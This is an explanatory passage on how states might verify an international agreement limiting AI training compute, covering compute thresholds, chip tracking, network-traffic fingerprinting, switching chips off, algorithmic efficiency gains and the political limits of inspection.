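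An agreement first needs a rule that inspectors can check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach, a compute threshold set at the level above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify how operators use all compute above the threshold, with the help of chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls.

Inspectors would have to check what known chips are doing and find undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses only the first task. It proposes a device that taps a data centre's network connections and captures the traffic for later checks. Each side would get evidence of what the other's chips had done without having to trust the other's processors. The device exists only as a schematic design.

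A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines several methods of checking that chips are not being used for prohibited training, including measuring their power use, heat and network traffic. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment would check that they stayed off. The draft compares this approach with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance.

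Switching chips off makes the inspectors' job easier, but the owner loses all income from the chips. States may also refuse to let foreign inspectors near computers that do military work. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only whether the methods are technically feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether states would accept the necessary monitoring.

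They also doubt that limits on hardware can last, because better algorithms will probably allow developers to build superintelligence with widely available chips. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would have many more sites to watch and might eventually have to monitor consumer graphics chips, which *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out. Verification may still last long enough to be useful if safety work catches up in the meantime.

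A new government could expel the inspectors, but its rivals would notice, whereas they might not notice it quietly breaking a promise. How much warning they got would depend on the computing capacity already in the country. A country with large, idle data centres could start a prohibited training run almost at once, while one that had never built them would need much longer. The draft treaty's discussion covers both preventing anyone from having the chips and preventing their misuse. Having fewer chips gives more protection against a reckless future government, but it also gives up more of their potential benefits to medicine and ordinary business.

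No two states have yet tried verification of this kind for AI. METR's pilot inside four American companies did not monitor an agreement to slow down. The channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* would let the American and Chinese governments warn each other of an accident, but neither could use it to verify what the other said about activity in its data centres.
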